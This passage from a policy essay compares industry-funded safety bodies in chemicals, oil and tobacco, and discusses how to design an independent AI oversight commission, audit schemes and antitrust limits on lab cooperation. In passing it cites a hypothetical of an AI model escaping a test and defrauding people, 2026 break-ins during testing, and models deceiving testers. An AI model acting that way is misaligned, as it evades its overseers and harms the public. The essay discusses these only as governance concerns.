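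A company as large as DuPont depends so much on the industry's reputation that improving it may be worthwhile even if others contribute nothing. Most companies are smaller and may stop contributing if they see others getting the same benefit without doing so. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution* describes the classic solution as mutual coercion that the companies agree on. Most may comply voluntarily, but only if someone forces the minority to comply too.

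### King and Lenox's comparison

King and Lenox tested Responsible Care with data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Of these companies, 130 took part in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large, so they owned about a third of the plants.

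The researchers first weighted each chemical by toxicity, using the smallest accidental spill that a company must report. That threshold is one pound for the most toxic chemicals, such as arsenic, and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol.

They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year. A plant's score was the standardised gap between its actual and expected emissions, so a high score meant the plant was unusually dirty for its size and type. They averaged these scores for each company, giving larger plants more weight, and measured how much each company's score fell from one year to the next.

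In 1990 the companies that took part were dirtier than others of similar size in the same line of business. After allowing for size, starting pollution and other differences, members' scores then improved by 0.045 points a year less than non-members' scores. The gap is small, about a ninth of the normal spread in yearly changes, but statistically significant.

King and Lenox also compared companies with themselves before and after they joined or left the programme, which removes permanent differences between companies that the first method might miss. The gap was no longer significant, but few companies had changed status, so an effect was hard to detect. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about concluding that the programme slowed its members down, but more confident that it had not sped them up.

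The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by almost half over the period. According to the company-level estimates, the yearly rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about two among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it.

The study has weaknesses. Its main model explained only about 7% of the variation in companies' yearly improvement, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than others, which would make them look dirtier at the start. The industry instead responded by pointing to changes it had made. By 2002, Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council was saying that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added compulsory security measures with outside checks, according to The Duke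 Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

### Did joining make plants dirtier?

Comparing members with non-members is difficult because companies choose whether to join. The programme will look worse than it is if the companies that join find it hard to cut pollution, and better if they were about to clean up anyway. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve this problem. They also criticised some of the data King and Lenox had used to estimate output, because a plant whose production had fallen by a fifth might report its output ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

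To estimate how membership in Responsible Care itself affects a plant's pollution, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with that plant. Suppose political pressure in New Jersey forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway. If Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member, although nothing else about that plant has changed. Economists can estimate the effect of membership by comparing many such cases. This method, known as instrumental variables, fails if the New Jersey clean-up also makes it cheaper to cut pollution in Louisiana, for example because engineers use the same equipment at both plants. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger ran statistical checks for this, but such checks cannot rule it out completely.

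Their final results, published in 2013, cover 3,278 plants belonging to 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining set a plant back by roughly four years of normal progress. Pollution per employee, their rough substitute for pollution per unit of output, was 15.1% higher.

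I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

An earlier draft, covering 2,735 plants, found an increase of 7% to 9% in air pollution per employee, but only in some of its calculations. In its simple averages, members' pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year, against 2.6% for non-members. The harmful effect appears only after correcting for who chose to join. The two studies use different methods, but neither found that the programme made the average member cut its pollution faster.

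The same two economists found much better results for accidents. Using data on 2,963 plants over the same years, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, showed a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Even on the smaller estimate, the programme saved $180 million a year.

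The difference between accidents and pollution makes sense because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Managers therefore have good reason to use any advice that might prevent an explosion. A voluntary programme can spread useful advice, but it has a harder time getting companies to spend money for someone else's benefit.

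### Outside certification made no clear difference

The American Chemistry Council approved compulsory outside certification in 2002 and required it from 2005. Every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years. This seemed to answer the main criticism of Responsible Care. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that said his research with Lenox had helped the programme achieve its promise.

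Later studies do not support this hopeful view. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Some older claims that certification reduced pollution rely on a 2013 draft of this study.

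Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that certification had no significant effect on accidents either. Using data on 1,136 plants, they compared the change in accidents at member plants after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same period. In their 2014 draft, they also found that membership no longer significantly reduced accidents between 1995 and 2010. The early gains may have faded, or the rest of the industry may have caught up.

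These studies could still have missed a small benefit. But the certificates covered management practices, and a company can have well-organised procedures and still emit as much as before. Certification made it harder for companies to lie about following the programme, but it did not make the programme more demanding. An AI lab could likewise pass an audit of its safety procedures while its model remains dangerous.

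The American Chemistry Council still publishes its own results. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017 and that nearly 1,200 plants undergo outside audits. The 2024 edition reported a 2% increase in the same pollutants, alongside a 14% rise in the number of plants reporting them. Readers cannot compare the two editions' figures for the fall in sulphur and nitrogen oxides, because the 2024 edition gives the change in emissions and the 2025 edition gives the change in emissions intensity. Neither edition's headline figures compare members with non-members, which would show whether the programme helps.

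### What the Deepwater Horizon commission advised

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, destroying the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killing 11 people. President Obama created an independent commission a month later. Its final report, in January 2011, called for stronger and more independent government oversight. According to Snow's *Spill panel*, the report also said that regulation alone would not be enough and that the industry needed to police itself.

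The commission's model was INPO. Morse's *BP Deepwater Horizon*, a summary for the British rail industry, stresses co-chairman Bill Reilly's point that self-policing should only supplement regulation. Scientific American's *Safety First* notes that inspections like INPO's would be harder offshore, because rigs and their working conditions vary more than the 104 US reactors did.

The commission did not trust the American Petroleum Institute (API) with the job. API writes many of the industry's technical standards and is also its main lobby group. ThinkProgress' *Spill Commission* quotes the commission as saying that API's lobbying "compromised" its ability to set reliable safety standards. API regularly opposed rules that regulators thought would make drilling safer, because those rules could raise costs. Federal regulators had relied on API's standards when writing their own, and the commission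 said API's shortcomings had "undermined the entire federal regulatory system".

API rejected the wider criticism, saying that a single incident should not cast doubt on the whole industry. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, API was already developing a safety programme for deepwater drilling, but the commission was doubtful about that effort too.

### What the industry built instead

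API founded the Center for Offshore Safety in 2011. As the commission had advised, the industry funded the centre, which worked only on safety and gave companies a place to share what they had learned from incidents. The commission had also advised that such a body be independent, but the centre belonged to API, whose lobbying had worried the commission.

API was a practical choice because it already had the members, money and engineers, which a new organisation might have taken years to assemble. But API now wrote the standard for safety management, ran the centre that reported on how companies were doing, and lobbied the government over what the rules should require. Federal regulations had made safety audits compulsory, but the audits were based on API's standard, so the government was again relying on API.

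The centre published its first annual performance report in April 2015, using its members' data for 2013. *Making Offshore Operations Even Safer* (Green, 2015), an article on API's website, highlights "three zeroes": no deaths, no losses of control over a well and no oil spills of 10,000 gallons or more. *Offshore Safety improving* (2015) reports that members also carried out 96% of critical maintenance, inspections and tests on schedule, but that the industry needed to put more emphasis on process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and leaks. The centre's director, Charlie Williams, said the industry was "even safer than before" (World Oil, *Center for Offshore Safety report*, 2015).

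One year of data cannot support that claim, and the centre had no earlier report to compare it with. The zeroes are good news, but they would have been unsurprising in an ordinary year before 2010, since disasters on the scale of Macondo are rare. They also cover only members' operations in the deepwater Gulf, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *COS report finds US offshore operations safer, can improve* (2015). They would therefore not include the gas well in shallower water off Louisiana that blew out in July 2013 and set a rig on fire.

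The maintenance figure is more useful, because late maintenance can be a sign of trouble before anyone gets hurt. It would be even more useful if the public could see which companies were late and by how much.

Bud's Offshore Energy, a blog on offshore safety, credits the centre with strengthening companies' safety management, improving the industry's safety culture and spreading good practice. But it says the centre has fallen short in gathering the data needed to assess the industry's performance. The case against the centre is weaker than the case against Responsible Care, because although the industry clearly rejected the commission's advice on independence, nobody has shown that drilling is more dangerous as a result.

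### Deception, free-riding and control by a lobby group

The cigarette makers' committee would have failed even with every company's full cooperation, because the companies were working together to deceive the public. Better rules for its grants would have helped only if they had also forced the companies to reveal what they knew.

In Responsible Care, by contrast, many members probably did want a cleaner industry, but they could not make the others contribute. However, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite a study of confidential industry documents which argues that Responsible Care was a publicity effort to hold off regulation. Even so, chemical companies had to report their emissions to the government, so they could not hide the basic facts as the cigarette makers had.

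Even with honest staff and diligent members, the Center for Offshore Safety may be unable to do its whole job. Suppose its data showed that a costly new safety device would prevent blowouts. The centre could recommend the device to its members, but recommending that it be made compulsory could put the centre in conflict with its parent organisation. There is no evidence that the centre has suppressed such a finding, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

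Exposing the cigarette makers took lawsuits and whistleblowers. Researchers could evaluate Responsible Care within about ten years because a federal law had made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the programme. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and this is still true of AI.

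## What makes such a body independent of the companies that pay for it

Power companies pay for NERC and nuclear utilities pay for INPO, so industry money alone does not explain why the tobacco, chemical and oil bodies fell short. The bodies differ more in what the paying companies control: who sits on the board, what the staff can see and publish, and what happens after a bad finding. It also matters whether officials can ignore the body's advice.

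| Body | Who pays | Who appoints or controls the board | Who grants access to information | Who decides what to publish | Who enforces | Must government answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Commerce AI commission | The Chamber | The Chamber | Witnesses, by choice | The commission | Nobody | No |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member labs | Member labs | Each lab, by choice | The Forum | Nobody | No |
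| Homeland Security AI board | Government | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Members, by choice | The department | Nobody | No |
| Hassabis's Standards Body (proposed) | Mostly the labs | Unstated, but independent members would hold a majority | Labs by choice at first, later as a condition of release | Unstated | The body, in its mandatory phase | Unstated |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Presumably the three founders | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | No |
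| White House accord | Each company | Each company | Each company | Each company | Nobody | No |
| FINRA | Member firms, through compulsory fees | Members elect seven governors; public governors hold the majority | Firms must provide it | FINRA, under rules the SEC approves | FINRA, with appeals to the SEC and courts | Yes, on proposed rules |
| NERC | Power companies, through compulsory charges | Members, who must choose trustees without industry ties | Companies must provide it | NERC and FERC | NERC, under FERC | Yes, on proposed standards |
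| INPO | Nuclear utilities | The utilities | Utilities, under pressure from their insurer | INPO, which keeps its ratings private | Other utilities and the insurer, through pressure | No |
| CAST | Its members, including government | Each member sends a representative | Whoever owns the data | CAST, with the data owner's consent | Nobody | It takes part in the decisions |
| Tobacco Industry Research Committee | Cigarette makers | Cigarette makers | Cigarette makers | Cigarette makers and their public relations firm | Nobody | No |
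| Responsible Care | Chemical companies | Their trade association | Each company, except for emissions data the law requires | The association | The association, which can expel members | No |
| Center for Offshore Safety | Oil and drilling companies | The American Petroleum Institute, its parent | Members | The centre, under its parent | Nobody | No |

Only FINRA and NERC can count on a government response, and only when they propose a rule. They are also the only existing bodies in the table that can make companies hand over information. INPO has neither advantage, but its members knew that the NRC could close their plants. The AI bodies mostly depend on information that companies choose to share.

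Thirteen bodies are too few to show which column matters most, because their industries also differ in other ways. For example, a nuclear utility had more to fear from an accident at another utility than a chemical company had from an accident at another chemical company, whatever the rules of its safety body.

### How companies influenced AI policy in early 2024

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that rapid change, unequal information and concentrated resources make an industry like AI especially prone to capture.

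In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked experts how regulatory capture works in practice. They define capture as a policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence. This definition excludes good rules that companies persuaded lawmakers to adopt, as well as bad laws that the industry had no part in.

Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews with experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics, and think-tank staff from the United States, Britain and the European Union. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed them a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

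| Channel of influence | Interviews that identified it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Information management, or choosing what to disclose | 9 |
| The status of technology executives and experts | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

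Most of the experts did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, the charge that a16z and Cohere have made. One of them said AI developers were not yet trying to protect their markets this way because they had not turned their products into successful businesses, a reason that no longer holds.

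None of the experts thought companies were then seeking capture through governance structures, such as the design of a regulator. Two years later, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were designing a standards body. The study is therefore a poor guide to what the labs might do with such a body, though it remains a useful record of early 2024. Its sample was small and not random. Its counts measure how often experts recognised a channel, not how much that channel changed any policy.

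In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to exaggerating what a technology can do, and searched for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none. The most common justification, which appeared in 16 articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

These numbers are weak evidence of how common capture is, and Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure that. Of the 100 articles, 25 came from stories that members of their research group had collected and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set but only 3% of the second. The articles were also hard to judge. Two people read each one and at first chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21, then settled their differences by discussion. The study is most useful as a list of mechanisms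 to watch for.

### When the largest payer threatens to leave

Suppose four labs pay for a commission with a budget of $200 million a year. All the figures here are invented. Lab A pays 35% ($70 million), Lab B 30% ($60 million), Lab C 25% ($50 million) and Lab D 10% ($20 million). The commission spends $140 million on staff and $60 million on computing.

The commission is about to report that Lab A's newest model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, and Lab A says it may leave. Without Lab A's money the commission would have $130 million, too little to pay its staff even if it stopped testing models. If Lab D left instead, the commission could make up for the loss by cutting a third of its computing, so it has less reason to fear offending Lab D.

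The remaining labs could cover the gap. If they split it in proportion to what they already pay, Lab B's bill would rise to about $92 million, Lab C's to $77 million and Lab D's to $31 million. Each would pay 54% more because a competitor had left, so Lab B would have a good reason to leave too. If it did, Lab C would owe $143 million and Lab D $57 million.

Lab A may never need to say any of this. A director who knows the figures might delay the report about Lab A by asking for another round of checks, while publishing one about Lab D on time.

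A compulsory levy removes most of the threat. If the law charges every lab above a certain size, Lab A still owes $70 million after it stops cooperating, unless it gives up the business that the law covers. FINRA's fees work in much the same way, because a brokerage that leaves FINRA can no longer sell securities to the public. Lab A could still lobby Congress to cut the levy, but that would be slower and more visible than cancelling a payment. The labs should not approve the commission's budget either, because together they could still cut its funding.

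A reserve is weaker, but the labs could create one without a law. A reserve of $200 million could replace Lab A's payments for almost three years, or those of Labs A and B for about 18 months. Adding 10% to every bill would take ten years to raise that much, so the founders would have to pay most of it at the start. A contract requiring two years' notice would be easier to arrange. After announcing its departure, Lab A would owe another $140 million over those two years, while the commission could publish its report and look for other money.

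Limiting each lab's share of the funding would help less than it seems, because with only four funders, at least one must provide a quarter or more of the money.

### Keeping industry money away from the standards

The Council on Foreign Relations piece instead proposes giving three jobs to separate organisations with separate budgets from the start: writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", building the testing equipment, and evaluating the models. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the specifications. The labs would pay, perhaps through MLCommons (an engineering group that produces AI benchmarks), for testing equipment that every evaluator could use.

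Having the labs pay for equipment but not standards makes good use of their money, because equipment is expensive and standards are fairly cheap to write. In the invented budget, the standards might cost $20 million of the $200 million, which Congress or a few foundations could afford. Lab A could then threaten to withdraw funding for the computers, but not for the work of defining a dangerous model.

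Neutral money is hard to find. The authors don't want any money that an AI company generates to influence the standards. Read strictly, that would rule out the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, and perhaps donors who made their fortunes from AI shares. Public money can also come with conditions. For example, officials told CAISI's staff to pause public reports.

AI labs can also influence the results through the testing tools they pay for. If they paid for excellent tools to measure a model's hacking skills but none to detect whether it deceives its testers, nobody could run a test for deception, even if the standard required one. The evaluators should therefore help decide which tools the labs pay for.

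Evaluation needs the most protection, because evaluators report bad news about particular companies. A levy suits this work better than donations, since it would keep funding tests in years when AI gets little news coverage.

### Why seven public members can lose to six

Suppose the same commission has a board of 13, with seven public members and six from industry, and a new rule needs two-thirds of the votes, which means at least nine. Even if all seven public members support the rule, they need two votes from industry members. Any five of the six industry members can therefore block it.

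A simple majority would let the seven public members pass the rule alone, but only if they all agreed. The "composition drift" that critics fear at FINRA could block the rule by affecting just one of them. If that member took a consulting job with a lab and began voting with the industry, the rule would fail by seven votes to six.

Requiring a two-thirds vote sensibly prevents a narrow majority from imposing something that no lab can carry out. But it also makes existing rules harder to change, and a new commission will have few rules worth protecting. Giving the public nine of the 13 seats would give it enough votes to meet that threshold, and would still leave four members to explain the engineering.

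Another solution is to let a simple majority tighten a rule but require two-thirds to weaken it. The industry would then need all six of its own votes and three public ones to weaken a rule. But mistakes would be harder to undo, and AI rules go out of date quickly. Rules could lapse after two years unless renewed, although the labs might then wait for them to expire.

A majority of public members does not make the body independent if the labs choose them. Hassabis promised an independent majority but did not say who would pick it. A supervising agency or a scientific academy could appoint these members for fixed terms that no lab could cut short.

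### Staff who expect to work for a lab

An examiner who hopes to join a lab next year has a reason to treat it favorably now. The experts in the 2024 interviews disagreed about how much such moves already mattered in AI policy, but several expected them to increase once rules existed. Two independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted it. Birhane and colleagues counted ten cases in their articles of people moving between government and industry. In four of these, an official still owned part of a company while in office.

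The usual remedy is a waiting period before an official can take an industry job. Wei and colleagues add that government ethics offices need people who understand AI companies, because reviews of conflicts of interest are less rigorous in AI than in older fields. One expert doubted that reviewers always know what different jobs at these companies involve.

Long waiting periods would also make it harder to hire. Few people can test a frontier model well, and some would refuse a public job that kept them from working at the labs for two years afterwards. The commission should probably apply strict rules to board members and senior examiners, who can change a finding, and lighter ones to engineers who maintain the computers. It could also pay people during the waiting period, which would be expensive at AI salaries but worth it to keep the public's trust in its reports.

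### Guaranteed access

Even a commission with its own funding and an honest board can examine only what companies let it see. Nine of 17 expert interviews in 2024 touched on companies' control of information. Experts said companies withheld important facts, such as the kinds of details about GPT-4 that OpenAI had disclosed for earlier models. One warned that companies could also answer official questions slowly or incompletely. The same expert said companies offered policymakers selected examples of responsible behaviour to suggest that regulation was unnecessary.

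Examiners would need guaranteed access to more than the model a lab is about to sell. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests, so examiners would also need the test records, the models that staff use internally, and versions without safeguards. They would need the right to ask for things the lab had not offered. A contract between the labs and the commission could grant all this, but a lab that broke it might delay the examination for months through a legal dispute. A law could instead make access a condition of releasing any model.

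The Council on Foreign Relations paper points out a difficulty that FINRA has never had. Testing a frontier model can produce information that is itself valuable to a hostile government, such as a new way to attack a power grid. If officials classify too much, the commission could in effect become part of the intelligence services, without their usual protections. If examiners avoid dangerous subjects altogether, an adversary may discover what the model can do before the United States does.

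A small group with security clearances could handle the most dangerous tests, while the rest of the staff worked in the open. The commission would have to withhold some findings, but officials could misuse that exception to hide findings that were merely embarrassing. Someone outside the agency, such as a judge or a congressional committee, should be able to review what officials keep secret.

### Deciding what counts as a risk

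Agenda-setting came first in the 2024 interviews. It may be the hardest influence to notice, because every published finding can be accurate. One expert complained that companies treated demographic diversity in AI-generated text and images as the main test of ethical AI, when it was a small part of the problem. A former congressional staffer said companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to disputing a strategy with the military using the military's own statistics.

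An industry-run commission could unintentionally mislead lawmakers about which AI risks matter most. If its report were full of careful results from tests of AI systems' hacking ability, lawmakers might think hacking was the main danger.

Congress could set the subjects in law. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes this for five subjects: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and models that act outside human control. A regulator could add subjects but not remove any of these, so the labs could not persuade it to drop an inconvenient one.

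The list still leaves out jobs, privacy and inequality, public concerns that a testing body should not ignore, according to the Council on Foreign Relations paper. There is a reasonable case for leaving them to other agencies, since a team that tests biological risks has no special knowledge of unemployment. But a commission that calls its report an account of "the risks of AI" should say which risks it has not examined.

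### Publishing, dissenting and getting an answer

A commission should be able to publish its findings without the lab's consent. It could give the lab 30 days to point out errors and details that would help an attacker, but the commission would decide what to change. If the lab asked the commission to keep a whole report on biological weapons secret, the commission could remove the instructions for making them and publish the conclusion.

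Labs might stop volunteering bad news if the commission published it. The commission could keep engineers' voluntary reports confidential, as the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) does with airlines' data, unless they describe harm to an outsider. It could still publish what its own examiners find, so that a lab can't hide a bad test result by volunteering it first.

If the board allowed dissenting reports, five industry members might still block a rule, but the other eight could publish the rule they wanted and the evidence for it. A precedent is Richard Feynman's personal appendix to the 1986 presidential report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Feynman, a physicist, wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. An agreed text might have played down that difference. Members could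 abuse the right to dissent, and six industry dissents on every report would confuse lawmakers. Requiring each dissenter to sign and to cite evidence would discourage the weakest dissents.

Officials would find it harder to ignore a commission's report if the law required them to respond. American law gives the Transportation Secretary 90 days to answer each safety recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. The Secretary must say whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none, and give reasons for refusing. Congress could require the same response to an AI commission's recommendations.

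A duty on officials to answer every proposal would suit an independent commission much better than one that the labs control. If the duty covered the Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, the three companies could largely set the government's agenda. It should therefore apply only to a body with guaranteed access, independent funding and the right to publish. Officials could answer with a refusal, so the duty would inform the public without forcing the government to act.

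### Dean Ball's competing overseers

The remedies so far assume a single commission. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that several private overseers compete for the labs' business. He bases much of the plan on an earlier paper by Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

Under Ball's plan, a legislature creates a public commission that licenses the overseers after checking their expertise and their independence from industry. Each overseer writes its own safety and security standards. A lab can choose an overseer or stay out of the system. If it joins, the overseer audits it once a year and certifies that it meets the standards. The public commission reviews the overseers from time to time and can revoke a licence for negligence.

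The lab's reward is protection from lawsuits when a customer misuses its model to injure someone or to steal or destroy property. The lab loses this protection if it behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The protection also does not cover harm from the lab's own use of a model. More than a year before the break-ins of 2026, Ball gave the example of an OpenAI model escaping from a test and starting to defraud people online. He thought OpenAI should be open to lawsuits in that case.

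Without a safeguard, labs would choose the most lenient overseer. Ball proposes that if the public commission revokes an overseer's licence, every lab that overseer certified loses its legal protection. The commission could revoke the licence if, for example, the overseer ignored problems at one company and that company's model caused a disaster. A careful lab therefore has a reason to avoid a careless overseer.

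The threat of revoking an overseer's licence would work best in an industry with many companies and overseers, but frontier AI has only a handful of companies. If all four labs in the earlier example chose Overseer C, revoking its licence would expose the whole industry to lawsuits at once. Officials might hesitate, and the labs would know it. The plan could limit how many of the largest labs one overseer may certify, but then each overseer would depend on one or two customers for most of its income.

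Ball also suggests rules for the overseers' staff and boards. These could require staff to sell their shares in AI companies and bar people who recently worked at a frontier lab from an overseer's board. The law could also limit the proportion of staff with industry experience. These rules would be useful in an industry-run commission too.

The plan's drawback is that some victims could not sue the developer. Ball would accept a narrower version, such as one that protects labs only when the damage is below $500 million. Even so, it is strange to reward a lab for passing an audit by an organisation it chose and could replace next year. An annual audit may also miss several new models.

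### Government examiners and public standards

ARI's plan starts with the government and brings in private firms later, if at all. It would apply to companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for these companies and examine each of them itself. Some examiners would watch a lab's safety practices continuously, much as Federal Reserve staff supervise the largest banks.

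Private verifiers could help once an official certified that there were enough competent ones. At first, the government and a verifier chosen by the lab would both examine each kind of risk. Later, two verifiers would do this, one chosen by the lab and one assigned by the government. A marked difference between their results would trigger a review. This is a good check on lenient auditors, because the lab's chosen verifier would know that an examiner the lab hadn't chosen would repeat its work. The government would still do some of the examinations so that its staff kept their skills.

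Labs would pay the verifiers through a fund that the regulator runs, and no verifier could take more than a set share of its income from one lab. Verifiers and government examination teams would rotate, with limits on taking jobs at the labs. Passing an examination would not protect a lab from lawsuits, which is the opposite of Ball's approach. Private verifiers could decide only whether a lab had followed its safety plan, not whether the plan was good enough.

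The plan protects examiners better from the labs than from politicians. A White House that can silence CAISI could also appoint a lenient regulator, or use emergency orders against a company it disliked. ARI would limit those orders to 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them. The rest of the plan depends on Congress to fund it and on officials to let examiners publish awkward results.

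California has started to build something similar. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), state officials recommended on 18 November that California set baseline standards and require independent checks on labs during training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and limit AI systems that design their own successors. Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the report.

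Governor Gavin Newsom had already signed two laws that provide some of the necessary structure. One creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. The other, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent verification organisations. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his plan, sponsored the bill. A California Assembly committee analysis described a version in which a state commission would write both minimum and stricter standards, and choose the auditors qualified to judge compliance with the stricter ones. Ball's plan would instead let private overseers write the standards.

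The November recommendations were not yet law, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027. Lawmakers took up part of the idea on 7 December with the ASSURE Act, which would put outside auditors inside major AI companies (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). Auditors who work inside a lab can notice problems that an annual visit would miss, but they may also grow friendly with the people they watch, so California would do well to copy ARI's rotation.

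A draft federal law, the Great American AI Act, would set aside for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (July 2026) reports that a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, grew out of that draft. The FRONTIER Act would require independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. Its sponsors also want uniform national standards to replace differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

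Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that OpenAI has endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside reviews. That support is welcome, but a lab can sincerely want audits and still prefer to choose the auditor. If the bill added a second auditor assigned by the government, a lab would find it much harder to satisfy the bill with a friendly report.

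## What competition law lets rival AI companies agree on

An AI lab that decides alone to delay a dangerous model faces little risk under competition law. But an agreement among rival labs to delay their models may violate American antitrust law, even if they sincerely want to prevent a disaster. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, which courts interpret as agreements that unreasonably limit competition. Anyone who loses money because of such an agreement can sue for three times the loss. An industry-run commission brings competitors together to discuss their products, so this law affects almost everything the commission might do.

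Courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever their effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits. Only competitive benefits count, such as a better or cheaper product. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden its members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had decided in favour of competition.

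Agreements about the pace of development can also break the law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four big American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing to delay pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI labs that agreed to slow development would have a much better motive, but they would also be agreeing not to compete on speed.

### The lawsuit over the September slowdown

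Within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They say the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly, leaving subscribers with less for their money.

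The complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* treats Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and other executives' public replies as acceptance, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The complaint cites no leaked emails or secret meetings. Amodei had written that some safety conversations between labs would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs use both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

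An older case helps the plaintiffs. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight, asking them to impose minimum ticket prices. The distributors did so, and the Supreme Court found an illegal agreement without direct evidence that they had spoken to one another. But in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court required more than a claim that rivals had behaved alike. Praising the idea of a slowdown is also very different from accepting a particular limit, and the plaintiffs would have to show that the companies did slow down and that this harmed subscribers.

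The plaintiffs' use of Amodei's remark about a waiver is troubling, because companies will stop asking in public whether a plan is lawful if asking counts as evidence of guilt.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a lab slowing down on its own. They also do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, according to *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026). Objecting to such requests would have been difficult because the Supreme Court has protected them since 1961.

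### Why rivals may lobby together

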